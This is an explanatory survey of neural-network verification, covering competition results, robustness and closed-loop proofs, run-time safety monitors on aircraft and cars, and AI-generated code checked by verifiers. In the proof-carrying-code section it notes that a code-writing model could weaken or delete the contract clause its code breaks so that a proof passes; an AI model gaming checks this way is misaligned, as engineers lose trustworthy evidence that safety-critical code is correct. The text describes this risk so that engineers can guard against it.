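VNN-COMP began in 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a group of related problems. The 2026 edition had 24 benchmarks in its regular track, which at least half the participants had voted for, and six in an extended track. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. The best tool on each benchmark scored 100, and the others scored a proportion of that.

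α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 in the regular track and the full 600 in the extended track. According to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, it had also won every year from 2021 to 2025. PyRAT came third with 1,814 and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, fourth with 1,726.

Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 2,279 points. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved 92% of the regular problems, compared with 94% for α,β-CROWN, and had no penalties in that track.

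The 2025 edition was smaller, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks and seven tools in the final ranking. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN scored 1,567 of a possible 1,600 points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228. The networks already had up to 138 million parameters. The benchmarks change from year to year, so the totals don't directly measure progress.

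α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the 2026 benchmarks give an idea of what the tools can handle:

| Network's task | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Choosing settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifying small photographs with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
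| Classifying small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying full-size photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who downloads one of these tools may get worse results than it achieved in competition, because competitors see the benchmarks in advance and adapt their tools to them. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 image networks, using about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. On 2,500 robustness problems for networks that read handwritten digits, at least one of the five CPU tools solved 1,913, but only 42 were solved by all five. A user therefore gains a lot from trying several tools.

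### Why some networks are harder than others

The number of undecided ReLUs, those that could be either active or inactive within the range of inputs being checked, is a better guide to difficulty than the number of parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, but some of those properties let only a single pixel change, which leaves few ReLUs undecided. Another benchmark, a controller for a small drone, has only 275 parameters, yet just two tools could prove any of its 68 true properties. To produce harder tests, researchers at George Mason University rewrite networks so that they compute the same function with more undecided ReLUs.

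Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are hard to verify for another reason. They multiply computed values together and use functions that are curved everywhere, so fixing every neuron as on or off no longer leaves a linear problem. The vision transformers in the table have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved, although each allowed pixel values to change by only one step on the 255-step scale. The largest language models have over a thousand times as many parameters as VGG-16, which is itself larger than these transformers.

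Developers can make a network easier to verify through certified training, which rewards tight bounds as well as correct answers. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed six networks trained this way to the 2026 competition. One of them correctly classifies 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer is correct and stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to two steps. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to eight steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Networks with ordinary training classify well over 95% of these images correctly, so the guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy.

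These networks are also still slow to verify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image, and on one of the networks it ran out of time for 14% of the images. A developer could accept such waits before release, since the proof has to run only once per version. But every retrained version needs a new proof, so the time adds up, and a timeout doesn't show whether the property is true.

### When the proof itself is wrong

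The calculations in the two-neuron example use real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, while subtracting it first gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

This caused trouble in 2025, when the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. They published two rankings, one strict and one that accepted counterexamples within a millionth of breaking the property. The looser rule raised the number of answers counted as wrong in the regular track from 62 to 495, because many properties that tools claimed to have proved now had an accepted counterexample. In 2026 the organisers required the counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly.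 If its output fell short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still got its points, but the organisers didn't use the result to penalise tools that had proved the property.

Rounding can also make a verifier calculate a bound that is slightly too low. Verifiers usually guard against this by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down, and PyRAT's developers say that its bounds account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. But a correct proof about real numbers doesn't cover the network's own rounding when it runs on the product's chip. Engineers need a proof that models the chip's arithmetic, or a margin large enough to absorb the worst rounding error.

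Ordinary software bugs are also a risk. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Marabou's handling of vision transformers. Marabou passed part of the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, which could report that no counterexample existed when the researchers expected one. At the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the regular track. Penalties cover invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, and one tool, Agate, received 955 because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

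The competition's scoring catches a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. ACT's result looks suspicious because it proved only 35 properties on the benchmark of photographs in 100 classes, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed problems for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. The competition results therefore can't establish whether ACT's transformer proofs are valid.

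Some entrants don't always attempt a proof. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score if the tool is right more than about 94% of the time. Two other entrants, NNV and n2v, include methods that give only probabilistic guarantees. A good score is therefore not enough evidence for a safety case.

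Benchmarks with known answers help check whether verification tools are correct. One consists of 100 logical formulas, half of which have a solution, turned into networks using a construction much like the one described earlier. Four tools got all 100 right. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of its 60 problems but received a penalty on the other one, so it ranked below Vibecheck, which solved 53 with no penalty.

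A proof certificate gives stronger protection because a separate, simpler program can check it. In the two-neuron example, the certificate would list the three final cases with a short argument for each. When both neurons are on, y = 2x₁ and x₁ ≤ 1. Doubling the inequality gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts the y ≥ 2.5 needed to break the property, so the certificate only has to record the multiplier 2 for this case. The checker repeats the arithmetic with exact fractions and confirms that the cases cover every possibility. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits.

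Certificates protect against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but they can grow very large when a proof has many branches. They also don't remove the difference between real-number arithmetic and the arithmetic on the product's chip. They matter more when an AI agent can write a leading verifier in two months, faster than most people could review it. The competition's organisers don't yet require a certificate for every proved property, but they hope to eventually. Counterexamples need no certificate, since anyone can run the network on them.

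### Describing what a camera sees

A proof of local robustness is useful against sensor noise and against attackers who alter images slightly. Like randomised smoothing, it guarantees only that the network's answer is stable, and that answer may be wrong, as when the network misses a pedestrian. The proof also doesn't extend to the next photograph, even one of the same scene a moment later. Shifting a sharp edge between black and white by one pixel can change some pixel values by 255 steps, the full range, while the proofs usually cover changes of only a few steps.

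The traffic-sign benchmark shows that test accuracy is a poor indicator of robustness. Two of its three networks recognise more than 95% of German test signs, and the third recognises 82%. Nobody proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them.

Some benchmarks are meant to represent real-world changes. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves slightly, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 problems. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The specification also converts each movement into a separate range of values for every pixel, and some combinations of these values match no real camera position. A few of the six counterexamples may therefore be images that no camera could take.

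Text has a similar problem. The safeNLP benchmark includes a network that screens medical questions put to a chatbot. Its designers reword each sentence in many ways, turn every version into a list of 30 numbers and find the smallest box that contains them all. Each property requires the network to give the same answer for every point in one box. Across the benchmark's two datasets, 662 of the 1,080 properties are false, but a point that violates one may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

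Object detection needs a more complicated property, because the network must locate objects as well as name them. The competition's version uses a simplified YOLO detector on images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The property holds if, after any small change to the image, at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 such properties. The property doesn't check that the box is in the right place, which a car would also need, and it can only be stated for an image in which someone has already identified the object.

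A more ambitious approach uses a second neural network to define the images. In one benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance ahead. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving 8 and finding counterexamples to 12.

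This property is much closer to what a driver cares about, since it concerns the distance to a vehicle rather than the brightness of pixels. But the generator becomes part of the trusted base. If it learned only from pictures of cars in daylight, the proof doesn't cover a lorry at night, and the verifier cannot detect the omission.

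## Keeping a machine safe when a network controls it

When a neural network steers a machine, each output changes the machine's position or speed, and the sensors feed the new values back as the next input. The proofs described so far cover the network's answer to one input at a time. To show that the machine stays safe, engineers also have to model how it moves:

ẋ = f(x, u), with u = N(x)

Here x is the machine's state (such as its position and speed), ẋ is the state's rate of change, and u is the command. The function f describes the physics of the machine, called the plant in control engineering, and N is the network. The plant and the network form a closed loop. In most products the network runs at fixed intervals, and its command stays the same until the next update.

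### Why a proof about the network is not enough

Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and a network sets its sideways speed to u = −3x metres per second. Two ReLUs can compute this exactly, as 3·ReLU(−x) − 3·ReLU(x), and a verifier can easily prove that the network always steers towards the centre.

If the network updates once a second, a car that starts 1 m left of centre moves right at 3 m/s for a whole second and ends up 2 m to the right. The next update takes it 4 m to the left, and the one after that 8 m to the right. If the network updates ten times a second, each update leaves 70% of the previous distance, and the car settles in the centre. The network and the proof are the same in both cases, so a proof of safety has to include the plant and the timing.

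### Enclosing every state the machine can reach

Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible starting states, usually a box, and computes a set that is certain to contain every state the system can enter. For each control period, the tool first bounds the commands the network could give anywhere in the current set, using the bound propagation described in the previous section. It then encloses every path the plant could take under those commands. Many tools do this with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval added to cover the error. The enclosure at the end of one period becomes the starting set for the next. If no enclosure touches an unsafe state, the system is safe for the span of time the analysis covers.

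The enclosures are larger than the true sets, and the excess can grow quickly. For example, suppose the steering network updates ten times a second and the car starts between −1 and 1 m from the centre. After one update, the true range is −0.7 to 0.7 m. A crude tool would bound u between −3 and 3, add a tenth of that to the starting range, and get −1.3 to 1.3 m, because it does not account for the fact that a car on the left always gets a command to go right. After ten updates, its range extends to 13.8 m on each side, while the car is really within 3 cm of the centre.

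Better tools use linear relaxation to keep the link between state and command, and they can split the starting set into smaller boxes, but neither method always works. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), the computed set for a learned planner with three layers of 256 neurons grew without limit, although the paths the planner produced stayed bounded.

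### The 2026 closed-loop competition

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, shows what reachability tools can currently do. In its 2026 category for neural network controllers, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results without ranking the tools. Some benchmarks include several controllers or starting conditions, so there were 23 separate problems. At least one tool proved the required property in 14 of them, and at least one found a violation in another seven. The other two remained unsolved for the full set of starting states.

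| Task | Time covered | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance when the car ahead slows | 5 s | All four tools proved it | 0.1–3 s |
| Simple aircraft model stays within limits | 2 s | Three tools found a violation | 2–7 s |
| Small drone reaches a set height and holds it | 5 s | Two tools proved it | 33 s and 58 min |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | Two tools proved it | 2 and 7 min |
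| Same robot, trained for robustness | 6 s | All four tools proved it | 2–33 s |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | 40 s | Unsolved | – |
| Cart balances a pole | 10 s | Unsolved for the full starting set | – |

Training a controller on sets of states instead of single points can make it much faster to verify. In the robot results, CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller but 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets.

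In the cart benchmark, the network updates every 0.02 seconds, so a tool has to pass its enclosure through the network 500 times. CORA succeeded only when each of the four starting ranges was shrunk to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking benchmark to its speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target. The starting states are also very close to that limit. At the nearest corner of the starting area, the fastest permitted start is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s. JuliaReach, another tool, could prove the property when the starting speeds were half as large.

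One benchmark tests a system related to ACAS Xu in a closed loop. Nine small networks advise a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend, and the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below another one. For an initial vertical rate of −22.5 feet per second, the tools proved separation when the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, but separation failed when the pilot always chose the one that brought the aircraft closer together. The tools checked only these two fixed strategies, although the property was meant to cover every choice a pilot could make.

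Update timing also changed a result, in the opposite direction from the steering example. A pendulum controller met its specification when it updated every 0.05 seconds, but failed when immrax, a tool from Georgia Tech, modelled the network as responding continuously. A proof therefore has to use the same update timing as the deployed controller.

All the controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, when five tools took part (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025). Four of them returned in 2026 and settled essentially the same problems. The main progress was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on one double-pendulum problem from 40 minutes to 14.

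Each of these proofs also covers only a limited period. The car-following proof covers five seconds, during which the car ahead slows only from 32 m/s to about 23 m/s. It does not cover what happens if that car keeps braking to a stop.

### Certificates that cover all future time

A certificate is a function of the machine's state that lets engineers prove something about the whole future by checking a single step. A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at a target state x*. It acts like a measure of energy that keeps falling until the system comes to rest. Let g(x) be the state one control period after x. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the conditions on a function V as:

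V(x*) = 0
V(x) > 0 at every other state in S
V(g(x)) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x) at every state in S

κ is greater than zero, and S is a region that the system can't leave once inside. For the steering network with ten updates a second, V(x) = x² works. Each update multiplies x by 0.7 and V by 0.49, so the last condition holds with κ = 0.51. With one update a second, each update quadruples V, so the condition fails. If the plant and controller act continuously, the last condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x, N(x)) ≤ −κV(x), where the left side is the rate at which V changes.

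Engineers must also show that the system can't leave S. They usually take a box of states and define S as the part where V is below some level ρ. Since V keeps falling, the system can't cross that level, and a separate check confirms that the next state is still in the box. Close to the target, V and its rate of change both approach zero, so a slightly loose bound can make the proof fail. In the continuous case, engineers therefore leave out a small area around the target and prove only that the system enters that area and stays there.

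A similar argument covers disturbances of limited size. Suppose wind can push the car sideways by up to 6 cm between updates. A car 20 cm from the centre is at most 0.7 × 20 + 6 = 20 cm away after the next update, so a car that starts within 20 cm stays within 20 cm. If the wind can push it by up to 10 cm, the argument guarantees only that the car stays within about 33 cm.

A barrier function shows that a system never enters a dangerous state, whether or not it settles anywhere. It is a function h that is negative in every dangerous state and satisfies the following condition for some α > 0:

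∇h(x)·f(x, N(x)) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The value of h may fall, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks as h approaches zero, so h can never become negative if it starts at or above zero.

For a car moving at speed v, at distance d from a stationary obstacle, with brakes that can slow it at 5 m/s², one such function is h = d − v²/10. Under full braking, d and v²/10 both fall at rate v, so h stays constant, and the car can stop in time from any state where h ≥ 0. This makes h a control barrier function, meaning that in every state with h ≥ 0, at least one available command satisfies the inequality. A particular network may not choose such a command, so engineers add a filter that changes the network's command when necessary.

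### Training a certificate and then checking it

Finding a certificate by hand is easy for one car in one lane but very hard for an aircraft model with twelve state variables. Developers therefore often train another neural network to serve as V or h. Training penalises violations of the conditions at sampled states. A verifier then searches the whole region for violations, and the developers add any it finds to the training data and retrain the network. Only the final check has to be reliable, as with CompCert's register assignments.

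Leaving out that check can be dangerous. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* compared its method with an unverified neural barrier function, which frequently failed to keep the system safe.

The tools from the previous section can check the condition. α,β-CROWN treats the plant, the controller and the certificate as one large function and looks for a state where the condition fails. According to Li and colleagues, it can check tens of thousands of pieces of the region at once.

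Barrier functions in continuous time are harder to check because the condition includes the network's gradient, which is a product of terms from every layer. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues bound such products with a simple inequality. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, which rearranges to:

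ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀

The right side has no product of two unknowns, so the tool can carry it through the network as a linear bound. Vertovec and colleagues used this method to verify larger barrier networks than the leading SMT-based methods could. It also works with curved activation functions, while earlier branch-and-bound methods for these certificates required ReLUs.

Researchers have extended learned certificates to other properties. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train a controller together with a certificate of contraction, the property that any two paths of the system draw closer. Contraction helps when a machine has to follow a moving target. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) covers string stability, which in a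 line of cars means that a small change of speed at the front doesn't grow as it passes back. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models write the certificates, and an SMT solver and Lean check them.

Exact checks are still difficult for large state spaces and deep networks, as Harapanahalli and Coogan point out. One alternative is to check the certificate while the machine is running. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) does this for the states the machine could soon reach, so the whole region doesn't have to be checked beforehand. The machine then needs a safe fallback if the check fails.

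### Handing control to a backup

Run-time assurance lets an unverified controller run the machine until a simple monitor detects that continuing could be unsafe. The monitor then switches control to a verified backup. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pioneered this design for control systems under the name Simplex. The backup can be much less capable than the main controller. For example, a car's main controller might plan a route through traffic, while its backup might only be able to stop the car.

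*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements for such a guarantee. The monitor must never accept an unsafe action. The machine must start in a region where the backup always has a safe action that keeps the machine there. The safety software must operate under the conditions its designers assumed. None of these requirements concerns the network, so developers can retrain or replace it without redoing the safety proof.

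ASTM, a standards organisation, published a framework for this approach as F3269. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), was written mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It divides the system into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. These parts must meet the assurance level that the aircraft's safety assessment sets, while the complex function can be software that couldn't pass conventional certification. The standard also allows a person to act as the recovery function.

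A braking monitor shows how the calculation works. Suppose a car travels at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup takes τ = 0.5 seconds to act and then brakes at a = 5 m/s². The car needs a distance of:

vτ + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m

The backup must therefore take over while the obstacle is still at least 50 m away. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel 2 m between checks, so the limit rises to 52 m.

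The 50 m figure is also correct only if the car keeps a constant speed during the half-second delay. If the network accelerated the car at 3 m/s² in that time, the car would cover 10.4 m and reach 21.5 m/s. Braking would take another 46.2 m, for a total of 56.6 m. Engineers can either use the larger figure or make the monitor cut the throttle at once.

### When the monitor's measurements are wrong

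The monitor relies on its sensor's reading, which can differ from the true distance. If engineers can show that the sensor never overstates the distance by more than 3 m, the monitor should hand over control when the sensor reads 53 m. The true distance is then at least 50 m, so the car stops in time.

Suppose that in heavy rain the sensor overstates the distance by 8 m. When it reports 53 m, the obstacle is really 45 m away. The car travels 10 m before the brakes act, which leaves 35 m, but it needs 40 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 35), or about 7 m/s (25 km/h). Every step of the proof is still correct, but its assumption about sensor error was false. A slippery road can make the assumption about braking false too. With a true distance of 50 m and brakes that achieve only 4 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

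A monitor that relies on the same vision network as the main controller would be worse still, because both would miss any pedestrian the network missed. Bansal and colleagues build on an earlier design that avoids this by giving the monitor a conventional algorithm for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It follows from geometry that this algorithm always detects an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and its settings. Shorter obstacles therefore have to be closer before detection is certain, which limits the car's safe speed. With the braking figures above, guaranteed detection at 50 m allows 20 m/s, and at 30 m only 15 m/s. The guarantee does not extend to identifying the obstacle.

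Large safety margins can also make a monitor too restrictive. One that treats every car ahead as a stationary obstacle would constantly interrupt normal driving. If the car ahead is also doing 20 m/s and can't brake harder than 8 m/s², it needs at least 25 m to stop, so the required gap falls from 50 m to 25 m. But the guarantee then depends on the assumed braking limit, and it fails if the car ahead stops in less than 25 m, for example because it hits a wall.

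Bansal and colleagues try to reduce unnecessary stops in another way. When their monitor rejects an action, it sends the network the limit that the action broke, and the network proposes a new action. The backup takes over only if the monitor rejects that action too. They also let the monitor use the network's lane detection, which safety standards normally prohibit, and derive conditions under which the original guarantee still holds.

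A machine that avoids collisions may still be unable to finish its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore adds a check on whether high-level commands would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

### Flight trials

Some military jets already use an early form of run-time assurance. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and, if that path leads to a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. It guards against human error, such as a pilot losing consciousness in a tight turn, but ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as one of its worked examples for F3269.

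The most detailed recent trial used the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test new flight controls. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails, which they tested in five flights in September 2024. Its backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant height. The system continually predicts what would happen if the turn began immediately and calculates the smallest safety margin, h, along that path. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

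command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0

β sets how early the system starts to intervene. λ rises from close to zero far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, to 1 at the limit, where the backup does. This gradual handover avoids the sudden switch of a simple monitor, which can be disruptive in a fast aircraft.

The pilot tried to break the limits, including a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet and the edge of a restricted area. Guardrails passed all 14 test points and kept the aircraft within its height and area limits, but the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had capped the g-force it commanded, and its simplified model implied that the actual g-force would never overshoot the command. The aircraft's real controls were more complicated than that. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better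 model. Their model also leaves out wind and treats the aircraft as a single point. The breach was harmless here, but it is the same kind of failure as the braking monitor's wrong distance bound.

Guardrails supervised a human pilot in those flights, but learned controllers have flown the same aircraft under a different monitor. The Air Current describes "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, they disengage the AI, stabilise the aircraft and give control to a human safety pilot. The Air Force used this system in its 2023 AI dogfights against a crewed F-16. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Over 21 test flights, the programme's developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software but left the safety trips, which had been in use since the late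 1990s, unchanged.

In April 2026, an AI agent on the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft. DefenseScoop (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, an Air Force account, describes a parallel programme that tested stricter safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. It gives no results for those rules.

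The safety trips are stronger evidence for separating the monitor from the learned controller than for a mathematical guarantee. The final backup was a test pilot, and a small uncrewed aircraft would need a recovery function that works without one.

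## Generating code together with a proof

When an AI model writes ordinary code, engineers can have it also write a proof that the code meets its specification. A small, separate checker then accepts or rejects the code and proof together before the product ships. This means engineers don't have to trust the model, just as they don't have to trust a neural network that a monitor can overrule.

### Proof-carrying code

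The computer scientist George Necula described this arrangement in 1997 and named it proof-carrying code. One use he had in mind was an operating system that runs a stranger's program inside its kernel, where a single bad memory access can crash the whole machine. The system could check every access while the program runs, but that slows the program down. It could also trust the program's author, but that gives no protection against honest mistakes.

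Under Necula's scheme, the receiving computer publishes a safety policy, such as "read only the data you were given". The program's author sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver works out from the program's instructions the logical formula that must be true for the program to obey. It then checks whether the proof establishes this formula and, if so, runs the program at full speed.

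The receiver computes the formula itself, so the author can't substitute an easier one. If someone tampers with the program in transit, the formula normally changes and the old proof fails. If the proof still passes, the altered program still obeys the policy.

This approach depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Similarly, it takes some effort to find the factors of 8,051, but only one multiplication to check that they are 83 and 97. In the 1990s, authors had to write the proofs by hand or use a specially built compiler, which in practice limited most policies to fairly simple rules about memory. A language model can now search for the proof instead, and the receiver still only has to check it.

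### From a requirement to a proof

Suppose an aircraft's control software must meet this requirement: "At each step, add the requested change to the elevator angle, but never command more than 25 degrees either way." (Elevators are the hinged surfaces on the tail that tip the nose up or down.) The software stores angles in thousandths of a degree as 16-bit numbers, which range from −32,768 to 32,767.

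An engineer, perhaps with a model's help, first turns the requirement into a contract:

```
NextAngle(angle, change)
  requires  -25000 <= angle <= 25000
  ensures   -25000 <= result <= 25000
  ensures   if -25000 <= angle + change <= 25000, then result = angle + change
  ensures   if angle + change > 25000, then result = 25000
  ensures   if angle + change < -25000, then result = -25000
```

The "requires" line is the caller's duty, and the "ensures" lines are the function's. The sums in the contract are ordinary arithmetic, with no limit on size. The model then writes a first draft, here in Java:

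```
short next = (short) (angle + change);
if (next > 25000) return 25000;
if (next < -25000) return -25000;
return next;
```

The draft looks right and would pass most of the tests a programmer might think of. A verifier checks each clause of the contract in turn, using a solver to search for inputs that violate it. For the fourth clause, the solver looks for a permitted angle and a change that add up to more than 25,000 but give a result other than 25,000. It might return an angle of 20,000 and a change of 15,000. Their sum, 35,000, doesn't fit in 16 bits and wraps round to −30,536. The function then returns −25,000, which sends the elevators to the opposite limit from the one the pilot commanded.

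The pipeline sends the broken clause and these two values back to the model as a correction prompt. The model's next draft keeps the sum in 32 bits:

```
int next = angle + change;
if (next > 25000) return 25000;
if (next < -25000) return -25000;
return (short) next;
```

The proof now succeeds. The sum lies between −57,768 and 57,767, which fits in 32 bits, so `next` is the true sum. The second and third lines return what the contract requires when the sum is too large or too small. On the last line, `next` is between −25,000 and 25,000, so converting it back to 16 bits doesn't change its value. The proof covers about 3.3 billion pairs of inputs. A fast computer could test all of them, but it couldn't test every pair of 64-bit inputs, and a proof for those would be about as short as this one.

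A proof can fail even when the code is correct. The solver may run out of time, especially on code with loops, and the model then has to supply intermediate facts such as loop invariants. But the model must not be allowed to change the contract, because deleting the clause that the code violates is often the easiest way to make the proof succeed. The faulty draft would satisfy a contract that kept only the first "ensures" line, since −25,000 is within the permitted range.

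### FORGE and its three robots

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a complete loop of this kind, FORGE, for controllers written in Java. Earlier projects mostly used models to write code in languages designed for proof, such as Dafny and Lean. Those languages are scarce in training data, and companies that build safety-critical systems rarely use them.

The model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program in stages, from the overall structure down to the detailed logic, and must use a restricted subset of Java. Each controller handles one event at a time using nested if-else statements. The outer level selects the robot's current mode, and the inner level selects the change of mode, in order of priority. The subset excludes many convenient features of modern Java because the next stage recognises the controller's logic from the code's structure.

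The next stage turns the Java code into formal models for three verifiers. The Dafny model comes directly from the Java code, while the other two come from a state machine that FORGE extracts from the code.

| Verifier | What it examines | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Each change of mode on its own | A branch with higher priority takes over, so the robot ends up in the wrong mode |
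| FDR4, a model checker | The whole state machine, with events in every possible order | The robot reaches a mode in which it refuses every event |
| Isabelle | The rules for changing mode, in symbolic form | A final mode has no rule for what happens next |

When verification fails, FORGE traces the problem to the lines of Java responsible and adds a repair instruction to the next prompt. It also rejects certain proofs that succeed only because there was nothing to prove.

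Wei and colleagues tried FORGE on three published designs. The smallest is a ground robot that drives forward and turns when it meets an obstacle. The second is a safety governor that can override an underwater vehicle's operator to avoid a collision. The third is a robot that searches for the source of a chemical leak, with one controller to analyse the gas and another to move. The finished programs had 221 to 618 lines of Java.

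All 15 runs, five for each design, ended with code that passed every verifier, while all 30 attempts to generate the code in a single pass failed. When Wei and colleagues removed the verifiers' feedback but kept the rest of the loop, including compiler errors, every run failed verification. The runs therefore succeeded because of the verifiers' feedback rather than the extra attempts.

If the runs were independent, fifteen successes support only a success rate of at least 82% at 95% confidence, and only for these three controllers. The contrast with single-pass generation may also be less alarming than it sounds, because some of the 30 failures may have been harmless. In the chemical robot, only Isabelle caught a final mode that was initially empty. A robot that has finished its mission and ignores further events is deadlocked under the verifier's definition, but it isn't necessarily dangerous.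 For such a mode, FORGE suggests adding a branch that does nothing each time the clock ticks.

### Proofs about extracted models

FORGE's proofs apply to the models it extracts from the Java code that the robot runs, and a model can differ from the code. In the elevator function, for example, if an extractor translated Java's 16-bit numbers into Dafny's ordinary integers, which have no size limit, and ignored the conversion, the sum would never wrap round. Dafny would then prove the faulty first draft correct.

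The extraction scripts therefore belong to the trusted base. They come to about 9,200 lines, roughly fifteen times as many as the largest of the three programs that FORGE produced. But the same scripts serve every project, so engineers can examine them once and improve them over time. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that engineers can even prove a mechanical translator correct, while a language model that rewrites code as a formal model offers no comparable guarantee. A faulty rule in a translator also needs fixing only once, whereas a language model can make a different mistake in each translation. The paper also recommends running the formal model and the real program on the same random inputs and comparing the results, which catches some translation errors with little effort.

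A second weakness of this sort is that FORGE derives the Dafny contracts from the generated Java, not separately from the requirements. Suppose a requirement tells the robot to turn when an obstacle is 5 m away, but the model writes 3 m in the code. The contract could then contain the same 3 m, and the proof would succeed. FORGE checks that every requirement is linked to some code, but the model supplies those links, and they don't show that the number is right.

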